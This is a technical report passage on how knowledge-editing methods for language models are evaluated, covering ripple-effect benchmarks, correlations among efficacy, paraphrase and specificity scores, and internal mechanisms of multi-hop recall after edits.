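The corrections raised scores far more for strong systems than for weak ones. In a test with the edits for 1,000 chains, MeLLo scored 14.4% on the original questions and 14.6% on the corrected ones, while GWalk, a graph-lookup method from the same audit, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. Dataset errors limit how well a good system can score, but they are not the main reason weight editing scores in the single digits.

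### Checklist for a published ripple score

1. Look for the unedited model's score on the same kind of question, under the same prompt and the same rule about written steps. Divide the edited score by it. Without a baseline, a low score could reflect the model as much as the edit.
2. Check how many facts in each chain are edited and whether the edited fact comes first or second. Failure is least surprising when the model has to combine two new facts or use a new one in the second step.
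3. Find out whether efficacy comes from teacher forcing or free generation, where the evaluator cuts off the answer, and whether the recall test took place at the same time as the ripple test.
4. Count the edits behind each figure. If two methods succeeded on different edits, use a comparison on shared edits or a score over all attempts.
5. For MQuAKE, note the version, the number of chains edited together, and whether one correct wording out of three is enough.

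## How the scores correlate with each other and with the strength of the edit

Editing papers usually report efficacy, paraphrase generalization and specificity side by side, but how much evidence each score adds depends on how it correlates with the others. If paraphrase scores rank editing methods in the same order as efficacy scores, they add little. If two versions of specificity rank the same methods differently, at least one of them is measuring something other than specificity.

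### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, designed their matrix for this kind of question. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates every measure with every other. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured traits such as courtesy and honesty by asking classmates for ratings and by giving a word-association test. The matrix has four kinds of cell:

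| Trait | Method | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability of rated courtesy | 0.82 |
| Same | Different | Rated courtesy and courtesy on the test | 0.13 |
| Different | Same | Rated courtesy and rated honesty | 0.74 |
| Different | Different | Rated honesty and courtesy on the test | 0.14 |

Correlations between different measures of one trait should be well above zero, which shows convergence. To show discrimination, they should also be higher than the correlations between different traits, whether or not those traits are measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among traits should also be the same under every method.

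The courtesy measures fail these comparisons. Classmates' ratings of honesty predicted courtesy on the test slightly better than their ratings of courtesy did. The gap between 0.74 and 0.14 is a sign of method variance, probably because classmates formed one general opinion of each child and based all their ratings on it.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ones. By that standard, agreement between a recall item and its paraphrase is close to reliability.

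They also warn that correlations shrink when the scores cover a narrow range. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add that the original guidelines do not account for measurement error and include no significance tests. They also object to treating the second dimension of the matrix as a nuisance. In their example, that dimension is the school subject, and a student's greater interest in physics than in biology is not an error. The same problem arises with languages in knowledge editing. A researcher who assumes that a model has one belief per fact will count a different answer in Hindi as method variance, but the model could equally have separate beliefs in Hindi.

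### Matrices for AI tests

In the largest application to AI, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 were meant to measure safety properties such as bias. The team dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the median one and four on which scores depended on following an output format, then correlated the models' rankings on the remaining 48. The result is looser than a true multitrait-multimethod matrix because nobody designed the benchmarks to cross every concept with every method.

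Capability benchmarks agreed with each other but did not distinguish one capability from another. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as well with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with those on another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed weakly or not at all. Safety benchmarks did clearly distinguish refusing harmful requests from refusing harmless ones, and models that did well on tests of one tended to do badly on tests of the other.

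Desai and colleagues also found strong method variance. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they predicted how well two would agree from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format. When they reduced format to whether or not another language model did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

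Their test of a single benchmark, BBQ, shows a problem similar to the one with recall items. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

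*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies the matrix to personality. It correlates models' scores on a new questionnaire with their scores on an established questionnaire for humans. It also separately compares the models' self-reports with human ratings of 2,500 responses.

A proposal from May 2026 comes closer to knowledge editing. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, treat paraphrasing, translation and assigning the model a persona as methods, and divide any observed change in its answers into three parts:

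$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=\Delta_{\text{trait}}+\Delta_{\text{method}}+\varepsilon$$

The last term is random error. One of their measures divides the average distance between a model's answers in different languages by the spread of its answers to paraphrases in one language. A value near 1 means that translating a question changes the answer about as much as rewording it does. Editing studies could use this comparison, since some edits that seem not to transfer to another language, such as those in Banerjee and colleagues' German tests, fail partly because the wording changed.

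Sakhawat and colleagues do not fill in their matrix with data, and without data the equation cannot separate trait from method. They also restrict the framework to answers that vary continuously, such as political positions, and exclude logic, arithmetic and code. Answers such as "Paris" and "Rome" probably do not vary in that way.

### Varying the protection of other facts

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether specificity scores respond when an editor protects other facts more or less strongly. MEMIT chooses its weight change Δ by minimizing

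$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{edits}}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other text}}\lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum pushes the layer to return the new value mᵢ for each edited fact. The second penalizes any change in what the layer returns for other text, and λ, usually 15,000, sets the size of the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried five values of λ from 150 to 1.5 million, each time making 2,000 edits to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) in one batch.

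The table gives their CounterFact results in percent. "Exact answer" is how often the model produces the dataset's answer word for word. "True object preferred" is the usual neighboring-subject score. The last column, their own measure, is the share of the ten most likely next tokens that stay in the top ten after the edit.

| Penalty λ | Exact answer | True object preferred | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
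| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 70.8 |

The two common scores vary by only 2.5 and 2.6 points, while the overlap varies by 29.2. Including the unedited model widens the overlap's range a little, because that model overlaps perfectly with itself by definition. Among the edited models alone, the overlap still falls by 22.9 points.

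Liu and colleagues conclude that the common scores are insensitive to the penalty and only weakly correlated with it. That conclusion is fair for exact answers, where the unedited model scored lowest. But the preference score fell slightly each time they weakened the penalty, and on Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) it fell much further, from 85.8% before editing to 68.5% under the weakest penalty. A small drop can also be correct, because this score only detects damage that makes the new object more likely than the true one.

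The zsRE results are stronger evidence against the usual scoring. Under the weakest penalty, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 29.4% of unrelated questions, yet the usual teacher-forced score rose from 38.5% before editing to 42.9% after.

The questions are part of the reason. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions and had GPT-5 nano judge whether the unedited model's answers agreed with the dataset's. Only 33% did. The teacher-forced score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer and is a weak measure of whether an edit destroyed that knowledge. On CounterFact, where 51% of answers agreed, the preference score separated the two groups better, at 97.6% when the answers agreed and 81.2% when they didn't.

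The overlap measure is limited too, because it considers only the first token after the question. A model that used to begin its answer with "The actor was" and now begins with the actor's name has changed its style but kept the fact. Editing in thousands of short zsRE answers could easily cause this change, and exact answers to unrelated questions did rise from 0.2% to 4.8%. The overlap also predictably follows λ, since the penalty restricts changes to a layer's output and the overlap measures changes to the model's output. Liu and colleagues accept that the penalty doesn't fully determine specificity. They don't report efficacy scores for the different values of λ, so some of the good specificity under strong penalties may come from edits that failed.

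### How firmly the model gives the new answer

The strength of an edit can also mean how probable it makes the new answer. Efficacy can't measure this, because it counts an answer as a success whether its probability is 60% or 99%. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit and EMMET give edited facts average probabilities of 98% to 99%, much higher than an unedited model gives the facts it recalls.

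Beyond some point, a stronger response to the recall item may go with worse answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) measured the probability of the new object on multi-hop questions where it was the wrong answer. For example, if an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the edited model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended. Editing with ROME raised the average probability of the new object on such questions from 0.27% to 41.03%.

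### Ten editing methods as a matrix

Liu and colleagues also compared ten editing methods on Llama 3, with 2,000 edits from each dataset. RECT, NAMET, PRUNE and AdaEdit, which this report has not yet introduced, are all locate-then-edit methods. Each cell below gives the CounterFact score, then the zsRE score, in percent. Common specificity is the preference score on CounterFact and the teacher-forced score on zsRE.

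| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Common specificity | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 18.0 / 40.6 | 11.8 / 2.0 | 83.4 / 39.3 | 97.4 / 57.5 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 / 71.0 | 51.5 / 69.2 | 49.2 / 36.7 | 9.8 / 15.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 / 90.8 | 77.2 / 86.9 | 87.2 / 45.3 | 67.9 / 63.8 |
| RECT | 96.8 / 91.8 | 79.2 / 88.0 | 87.9 / 43.3 | 74.1 / 71.8 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 / 92.3 | 80.3 / 88.4 | 87.7 / 43.3 | 73.8 / 71.6 |
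| NAMET | 97.4 / 92.5 | 80.4 / 88.5 | 87.7 / 43.7 | 73.8 / 71.2 |
| PRUNE | 97.5 / 92.5 | 80.2 / 88.4 | 87.8 / 43.3 | 73.8 / 71.7 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 / 92.7 | 91.6 / 90.3 | 84.1 / 48.0 | 59.7 / 43.6 |
| PMET | 99.2 / 93.2 | 92.3 / 90.6 | 83.9 / 47.8 | 58.8 / 42.2 |
| EMMET | 99.8 / 97.0 | 89.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 42.7 | 71.3 / 68.7 |

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the methods two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs that two scores put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on each score:

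$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(45-t_1)(45-t_2)}}$$

On CounterFact, the efficacy and paraphrase scores rank 40 pairs in the same order and 4 in opposite orders, and 1 pair is tied on efficacy. Kendall's τ is therefore 36/√(44 × 45), or 0.81.

Between the two datasets, Liu and colleagues report a tau of 0.98 for efficacy and 0.88 for paraphrase, but only 0.28 for exact answers and −0.09 for common specificity. These values match the table only if the unedited model is counted as an eleventh method. For the ten methods alone, the values are 0.98, 0.90, 0.16 and 0.07, which lead to the same conclusion.

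The next table gives tau between scores across the ten editing methods, treating the scores as traits and the datasets as measurement methods. Bold values compare the same score on different datasets.

| | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact overlap | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact paraphrase | 0.81 | | | | |
| CounterFact overlap | −0.28 | −0.37 | | | |
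| zsRE efficacy | **0.98** | 0.85 | −0.28 | | |
| zsRE paraphrase | 0.93 | **0.90** | −0.28 | 0.98 | |
| zsRE overlap | 0.04 | −0.16 | **0.69** | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Overlap passes both of Campbell and Fiske's tests because its scores agree across datasets and have little or no positive correlation with any other measure. It therefore measures something that efficacy does not.

The rankings don't show that efficacy and paraphrase scores measure distinct traits. The paraphrase ranking on zsRE correlates more strongly with the efficacy ranking on CounterFact (0.93) than with the paraphrase ranking on CounterFact (0.90). The difference is tiny, but if paraphrase scores measured a distinct trait, the correlation between the two paraphrase rankings should be clearly the higher one.

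A paraphrase score is therefore weak as separate evidence for a belief. It mainly confirms that the new answer does not depend on one exact wording. Even the four disagreements in ranking on CounterFact contain little information. Two come from gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points between PRUNE and methods nearly identical to it. The other two involve EMMET, which has the highest efficacy but trails AdaEdit and PMET by two or three points on paraphrases. Rankings ignore the size of scores, however, and MEMIT's paraphrase score is 17 points below its efficacy. That gap is a useful measure of how well an edit carries over to other wordings, though it barely changes the order of the methods.

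The near-zero agreement for common specificity overstates the problem because it compares two different formulas. zsRE has no false object to compare with the true one, so it can't use CounterFact's preference score. On CounterFact, the preference score never contradicts the overlap ranking if we exclude WISE, which made few successful edits. On zsRE, the teacher-forced score has almost no relation to overlap (τ = −0.05), and the two methods with the highest scores, AdaEdit and PMET, changed the model's predictions more than any other method except RLEdit. The low agreement therefore seems to come mostly from the zsRE score. Exact-answer scores use the same formula on both datasets and still agree poorly, but they never exceed 10% on zsRE.

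#### What ten methods can support

These correlations are based on fewer than ten independent observations because several methods have nearly the same scores. MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT are within 1.2 points of each other on every score in the table, and AdaEdit and PMET are almost as close. WISE and RLEdit are far from the rest, and 17 of the 45 pairs include at least one of them. Without these two methods, the tau between efficacy and paraphrase falls from 0.81 to 0.69 on CounterFact but is still 0.96 on zsRE.

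In Liu and colleagues' results for two other models, with nine methods each, the CounterFact correlation is 0.94 for GPT-2 XL and 0.81 for Qwen 2.5. The Qwen figure deserves little weight because eight of the nine methods have an efficacy between 98.9% and 99.9%, the kind of narrow range that Campbell and Fiske warned about.

The most important column, portability, is missing, but the MQuAKE results for GPT-J allow a crude comparison across four methods. From lowest to highest, the order is fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT for efficacy and fine-tuning, MEMIT, ROME, MEND for accuracy on multi-hop questions. Three pairs of methods fall in the same order on both measures and three in the opposite order, so tau is zero. Four methods are too few to establish much, but nothing here suggests that efficacy predicts accuracy on questions about an edit's consequences the way it predicts accuracy on paraphrases.

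### Correlations across methods, models and facts

All the correlations in the matrix are computed across editing methods. An engineer can use them to judge whether an editor that does well on one score will also do well on another.

Correlations across models, like those in the benchmark study, show whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at another. Differences in model size alone can produce such correlations. Kearns found that standard factor models fitted to public leaderboard results produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models could likewise recall more facts and draw more inferences even if their recall of a particular fact were unconnected to their inferences from it.

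The correlation that matters for the validity of a recall item is the one across facts, within one model and one editing method. If the item measures a belief about where the Louvre is, the answer about the country should change when, and only when, the item's answer changes. Scores can correlate perfectly across methods even if this is false. Suppose method A changes the recall answer for 50 of 100 facts and produces the right consequences for 50, while method B does each for 90. B scores higher on both tests. But if 25 facts pass both tests under A and 81 under B, the overlap is what we would expect by chance (0.5 × 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.9). Under either method, knowing that a fact passed the recall test would then not help predict whether its consequences had changed.

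No published study seems to report this correlation. Huang and colleagues come close by calculating, for each edit, how many related facts changed as they should. But they compare these rates with how close the related facts' keys are to the edited fact's key, not with success on the recall item. Related facts changed correctly most often when the keys were moderately close, and very close keys could make the results worse when the facts needed different answers. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) likewise relates ripple effects to the similarity of gradients, not to recall success.

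Researchers can't calculate the correlation from RippleEdits scores either, because the benchmark keeps only successful edits, so recall has the same value for every remaining fact. Cohen and colleagues also left out paraphrase tests because CounterFact already has them, so neither dataset can fill a whole correlation matrix.

Including the failed edits would not be enough when nearly all edits succeed. Let r be the share of cases that pass the recall test and c the smaller share that pass the consequence test. The highest possible correlation between the two results is

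$$\phi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-c)}}$$

For GPT-J after MEMIT edits on MQuAKE (r = 0.913, c = 0.07), the correlation could not exceed 0.08, even if the model answered multi-hop questions only when it could recall all of their facts. A low correlation in such data would therefore provide almost no information about recall items.

A better study would measure probabilities instead of passes and failures, and would make each edit at several strengths. It could take two facts about each subject, such as the Louvre's city and the year it opened, and edit one of them at random. Each fact would be tested with a recall item and with a question that depends on it, such as the country or the century. If the edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the probabilities of "Rome" as the city and "Italy" as the country should rise together as the edit gets stronger, while the answers about the date should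 not change. Some subjects may be easier both to edit and for the model to reason about, which would confound a simple correlation across facts. Comparing each fact with itself at different edit strengths removes this confound.

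## Evidence from inside the model

Editing a model's stored location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome changes some of the network's weights, and any other answer that depends on those weights may change too. These may not be the answers that logically depend on where the Louvre is. Researchers have looked inside models for measurements that predict which answers will change. They have also traced how a model gets from one fact to the next, to find the step at which an edit stops affecting the answer.

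### Facts that share weights

The gradient of an answer's probability gives, for every weight in the network, how fast that probability would rise if the weight increased. If two answers have similar gradients, a change to the weights that makes one more likely should do the same for the other. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* turns this idea into a score called GradSim:

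$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here x is the fact to be edited, y is a related fact, q and a are each fact's question and original answer, and θ is all the weights.

Suppose a network has only three weights. The gradient is (3, 4, 0) for Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, (4, 3, 0) for his language, and (0, 0, 5) for an unrelated fact. Each gradient has length 5, so the similarity between citizenship and language is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and the similarity between citizenship and the unrelated fact is 0. A small step of 0.001 × (3, 4, 0) raises the probability of the citizenship answer by 0.025 and of the language answer by 0.024, and doesn't change the probability of the answer for the unrelated fact.

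GradSim uses only the original answers, "United States" and "English". If an edit makes DiCaprio Syrian, the language answer should become "Arabic", which is not in the formula. The score still predicted correct consequences. The study used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), mostly with the popular set of RippleEdits. GradSim's correlation with success on facts that should change reached 0.85. The results form two clusters, which the study attributes to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation by itself, so 0.85 may overstate how well the score predicts differences among successful edits.

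On facts that should stay the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in log-probability. The likelier explanation is that changing shared weights can raise or lower the log-probability of an unedited answer, so similarity predicts the size of the change but not its direction. The study's interpretation, that the score matters only where knowledge should change, is hard to accept because the weights contain no record of which facts an edit should leave alone. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) ignored direction and found rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.60 between GradSim and the size of the change in log-probability on unedited facts.

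#### Three kinds of failure

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* also examines three ways edits go wrong. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language. When the researchers edited Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, in one language, it often failed to give the new answer in the other.

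The paper's abstract links all three failures to very low gradient similarity, but its results support this only for the language barrier, where similarity was mostly near zero. For negation, similarity was very high, and the probabilities of the plain and negated sentences rose almost in proportion. When the question asked for a language, the wrong answer "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than the right answer "Arabic".

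A simpler account fits all three. Gradient similarity predicts where an edit's effects will spread, whether or not they should. For example, a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words and seem to use many of the same weights, although they need opposite answers.

### Entangled representations

Computing a gradient for every fact is expensive, so Baser and colleagues compare hidden states instead. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at some point in the network. Their score, CLaRE, uses the state h at the last token of the subject's name:

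$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

They take h from the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for facts, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. They call two facts entangled if the pair's score is high.

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from MQuAKE, RippleEdits and a third dataset. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact to edit and one to leave alone. They made the edits with five methods and measured how much the model's output for the unedited fact changed. Across all 30 combinations of model, method and measure, CLaRE's scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.83 with the observed change, compared with 0.53 for GradSim. CLaRE's relative gain over GradSim, calculated for each combination and then averaged, was 62.2%.

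These correlations are probably higher than they would be for random pairs, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes under AlphaEdit. A second analysis, which the paper describes as using the same pairs, also gives lower correlations for Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71) than the main results do (0.80 to 0.88). Even the lower correlations are well above GradSim's.

CLaRE predicts how much an edit will change the model's output for an unedited fact, but not whether the change is an improvement or an error. The entangled facts also have little logical connection to each other. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a citizen of the UK has an entanglement score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the links join facts about different subjects. Some of this entanglement may come from wording, since the collection uses only 212 sentence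 formats. Two sentences that begin "The place of birth of" may have similar hidden states just because they share those words.

#### Neighbors in a knowledge graph

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, compared the two kinds of closeness directly. They built two graphs from about 30,000 Wikidata facts. One links facts that share an entity, as in an ordinary knowledge graph. The other links facts that GPT-2 XL represents similarly. After editing the model, they measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a sentence lower probability. The table shows the average change for other facts after 200 MEMIT edits concentrated in one part of the knowledge graph.

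| Distance from an edited fact | In the knowledge graph | In the similarity graph |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −0.66 | 1.18 |
| Two steps | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| No connection | 2.61 | −0.80 |

The edit did the most damage to facts with no connection to it in the knowledge graph. In the similarity graph, the damage fell with distance from the edit. Wang and colleagues also used a series of 100 edits to build a third graph, which links each edited entity to the entities that its edit affected most. As they added edits, this graph became more like the similarity graph and less like the knowledge graph.

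The pattern is not consistent across methods. After 50 scattered ROME edits, perplexity rose by roughly 980 to 1,000 at every distance in the similarity graph, because the model had broken down altogether. There is therefore stronger evidence that distance in a knowledge graph predicts damage poorly than that embedding similarity predicts it well.

Internal structure does have some relation to logic, however. Huang and colleagues, who developed JNO, measured how strongly pretraining had tied facts together in the weights of GPT-J. For most editing methods, stronger ties were associated with more correct changes to related facts, and less strongly with unwanted changes. This may be because training text often mentions a fact and its consequences together. But unwanted changes were more common where the facts to be preserved were densely packed, without a matching increase in wanted changes.

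All of this evidence is correlational. Verma and colleagues came closest to an experiment when they made a model's keys more similar across languages, and the effect on editing was uneven.

### How an edit misses the second step

Multi-hop questions allow a more detailed account, because a model has to find one fact before it can look up the next. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied unedited models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They describe three stages:

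1. In the early layers, the model works out that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon. This information appears at the token "Imagine". Lennon is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries the information to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the later layers, the model looks up Lennon's spouse and arrives at Yoko Ono.

To find these stages, the researchers copied hidden states into a second prompt that makes the model describe what each state represents. In Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, 32 layers), on questions the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5. On questions it got wrong, both appeared about three or four layers later.

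Each layer has its own weights and processes each token only once. If the model identifies Lennon late, the layers that could have retrieved his spouse's name may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could attempt the lookup again. Depending on the model, this corrected up to 66% of failed cases. That is an upper limit, because they counted a case as corrected if any choice of layers produced the right answer.

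The middle stage had the weakest support. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at the last token at layer 14.3 on average, slightly after the final answer. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, later found the expected order in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The bridge entity appeared at its first position at layer 6.3 and at the last token at layer 13.2, and the answer followed at layer 18.8. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, they also replaced the internal representation of France at the last token with that of China, which should change the answer to "Renminbi". Such swaps changed the answer as expected 85% of the time in Llama 3 and 97% in Qwen 2.5.

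Suppose ROME edits Lennon's spouse at layer 5. The edit responds to the key for the name "John Lennon", but the two-step question never contains that name. The model identifies Lennon only after layer 5, so the unedited later layers still supply "Yoko Ono". If ROME instead edits the performer of "Imagine", the question contains the title, so the edit takes effect early enough for the later layers to look up the new performer's spouse.

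Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) confirmed the asymmetry on GPT-J in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. After they used PMET to edit early layers, the model answered 64.3% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7%, presumably on the original answers, so the second kind of question was only slightly harder before editing.

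#### Editing at different depths

If this account is right, editing at a later layer should help when the edited fact is the second step and hurt when it is the first. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests both predictions on GPT-J, using separate sets of questions for the two positions. "Recalled" is the percentage of edits for which the model gave the new answer to a reworded recall item. The last row shows the results of a remedy the study calls redundant editing, which applies the same ROME edit separately at six layers between 5 and 20 and then combines the edits.

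| Edited layer | Edited fact first: recalled | Edited fact first: two-step question | Edited fact second: recalled | Edited fact second: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Both predictions hold, and the two-step scores understate the effect because late edits also work less well when the prompt is reworded. The keys for a name in two differently worded prompts have a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. Dividing each two-step score by the corresponding recall score corrects for this. The ratio rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20 when the edited fact comes second, and falls from 31% to 10% when it comes first.

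Editing six layers raised the average two-step score from 16.1% to 31.6%, but I would not read that as better reasoning without further evidence.

The whole gain comes from questions where the edited fact is second in the chain, so the right answer is the new object itself. When the edited fact is first, the model has to go on from the new object to a different answer, and the score fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. Specificity on CounterFact also dropped from 76.3% to 17.0%. A model that produces the new object too readily will get many of the questions with the edited fact second right without chaining any facts.

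The new object also interferes when the edited fact comes first. The study counted correct answers before and after barring the models from giving the intermediate answer. The count rose only from 121 to 125 for unedited GPT-J, but from 85 to 121 after an edit at layer 5. (The scoring here must be looser than in the table, since 28.3% of the 240 questions is only 68.) This suggests that after an early edit to the first fact, the model can still find the final answer almost as often as before, but the intermediate answer is so strong that the model often gives it instead.

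### Putting the new fact on both paths

Zhang and colleagues propose a more selective remedy, IFMET. It edits the early layers with the plain sentence, then edits deeper layers with a two-step sentence, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The table shows results, in percent, on GPT-J with parts of the method removed.

| Edit | Multi-hop questions | Recall items |
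|---|---|---|
| PMET, early layers only | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| Full IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 |
| Second edit uses the plain sentence | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Second edit goes to early layers | 15.1 | 99.6 |
| Deep edit only | 23.1 | 66.6 |

A deep edit with the plain sentence adds little, so depth alone is not enough. The last row matters most for recall items because the deep edit did worse than PMET on recall but better on multi-hop questions. A researcher who chose between the two by efficacy would therefore pick the edit whose new fact the model uses less. However, Zhang and colleagues built the two-step sentences from MQuAKE's own facts, so some may closely resemble the test questions.

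Yao and colleagues avoid that problem in CaKE, which fine-tunes all layers on invented tasks. To teach that a person is now a citizen of Japan, they might write that Japan appears on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, then ask which page the person's country appears on. Another task describes three people's clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model must use the new fact early in the first task and late in the second. Neither task involves a real consequence of the edit.

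On MQuAKE's invented edits, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) correctly answered 90.6% of single-step questions and 57.3% of multi-hop questions when edited with CaKE, compared with 86.8% and 17.6% when edited with ROME. The single-step questions, which test recall, therefore barely distinguish two methods that differ by about 40 points on questions that require using the fact.

But the unedited model scored only 27.0% on multi-hop questions, presumably graded against the original answers. An edited fact should not be twice as usable as an ordinary one, so the training tasks probably also taught the model to combine facts in general. Training on similar tasks about unedited facts, followed by a ROME edit, would show how much of the gain came from this general skill. Model size also matters. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, fine-tuning on the plain facts alone reached 53.2%, compared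 with 65.4% for CaKE.

### Where a fact is and where editing works

The layer account might imply that each fact should be edited where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests that idea on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, the study used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to the right answer, then edited the fact at various layers with ROME. It measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

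At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between causal tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. The finding still held in the study's tests of other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Layer choice explained less of the variation in those tests, 58.5% on average, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

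The study suggests this is because many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Causal tracing finds where the network carries a fact, which may differ from where an edit can change the output.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. They found that editing one fixed layer per model often works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. For Llama 2 on zsRE, efficacy was 96.7% with the fixed layer and 96.9% with the best one. The good layers differed between models but were much the same across datasets. To find them with little computation, Datta and colleagues compare the gradients for the old and new answers in each layer. This method beat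 causal tracing on their overall score, but only by about 2% on average.

Both studies choose layers mainly by success on recall items, which may be the wrong target. On GPT-2 XL, editing the layer chosen by Datta and colleagues instead of random layers raised efficacy on zsRE from 85.4% to 98.5%, but portability barely changed, from 47.8% to 47.6%. On Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), portability rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. Nobody seems to have tested whether tracing predicts the layers at which an edit will carry over to a fact's consequences.

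### One source or several?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model retrieves the same fact from early layers when the question names the subject, and from deeper layers when the model has to infer the subject. If so, the model has two copies of the fact, which agree only because it learned both in training. A fact-recall question would then measure the early copy, and reasoning would often depend on the deeper one.

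Alternatively, much as suggested earlier for names in different languages, the unedited model may always look up Spain's capital in the deeper layers. An edit at layer 5 may supply a new answer before that lookup, but only when the question names Spain. If so, both original answers came from the same place.

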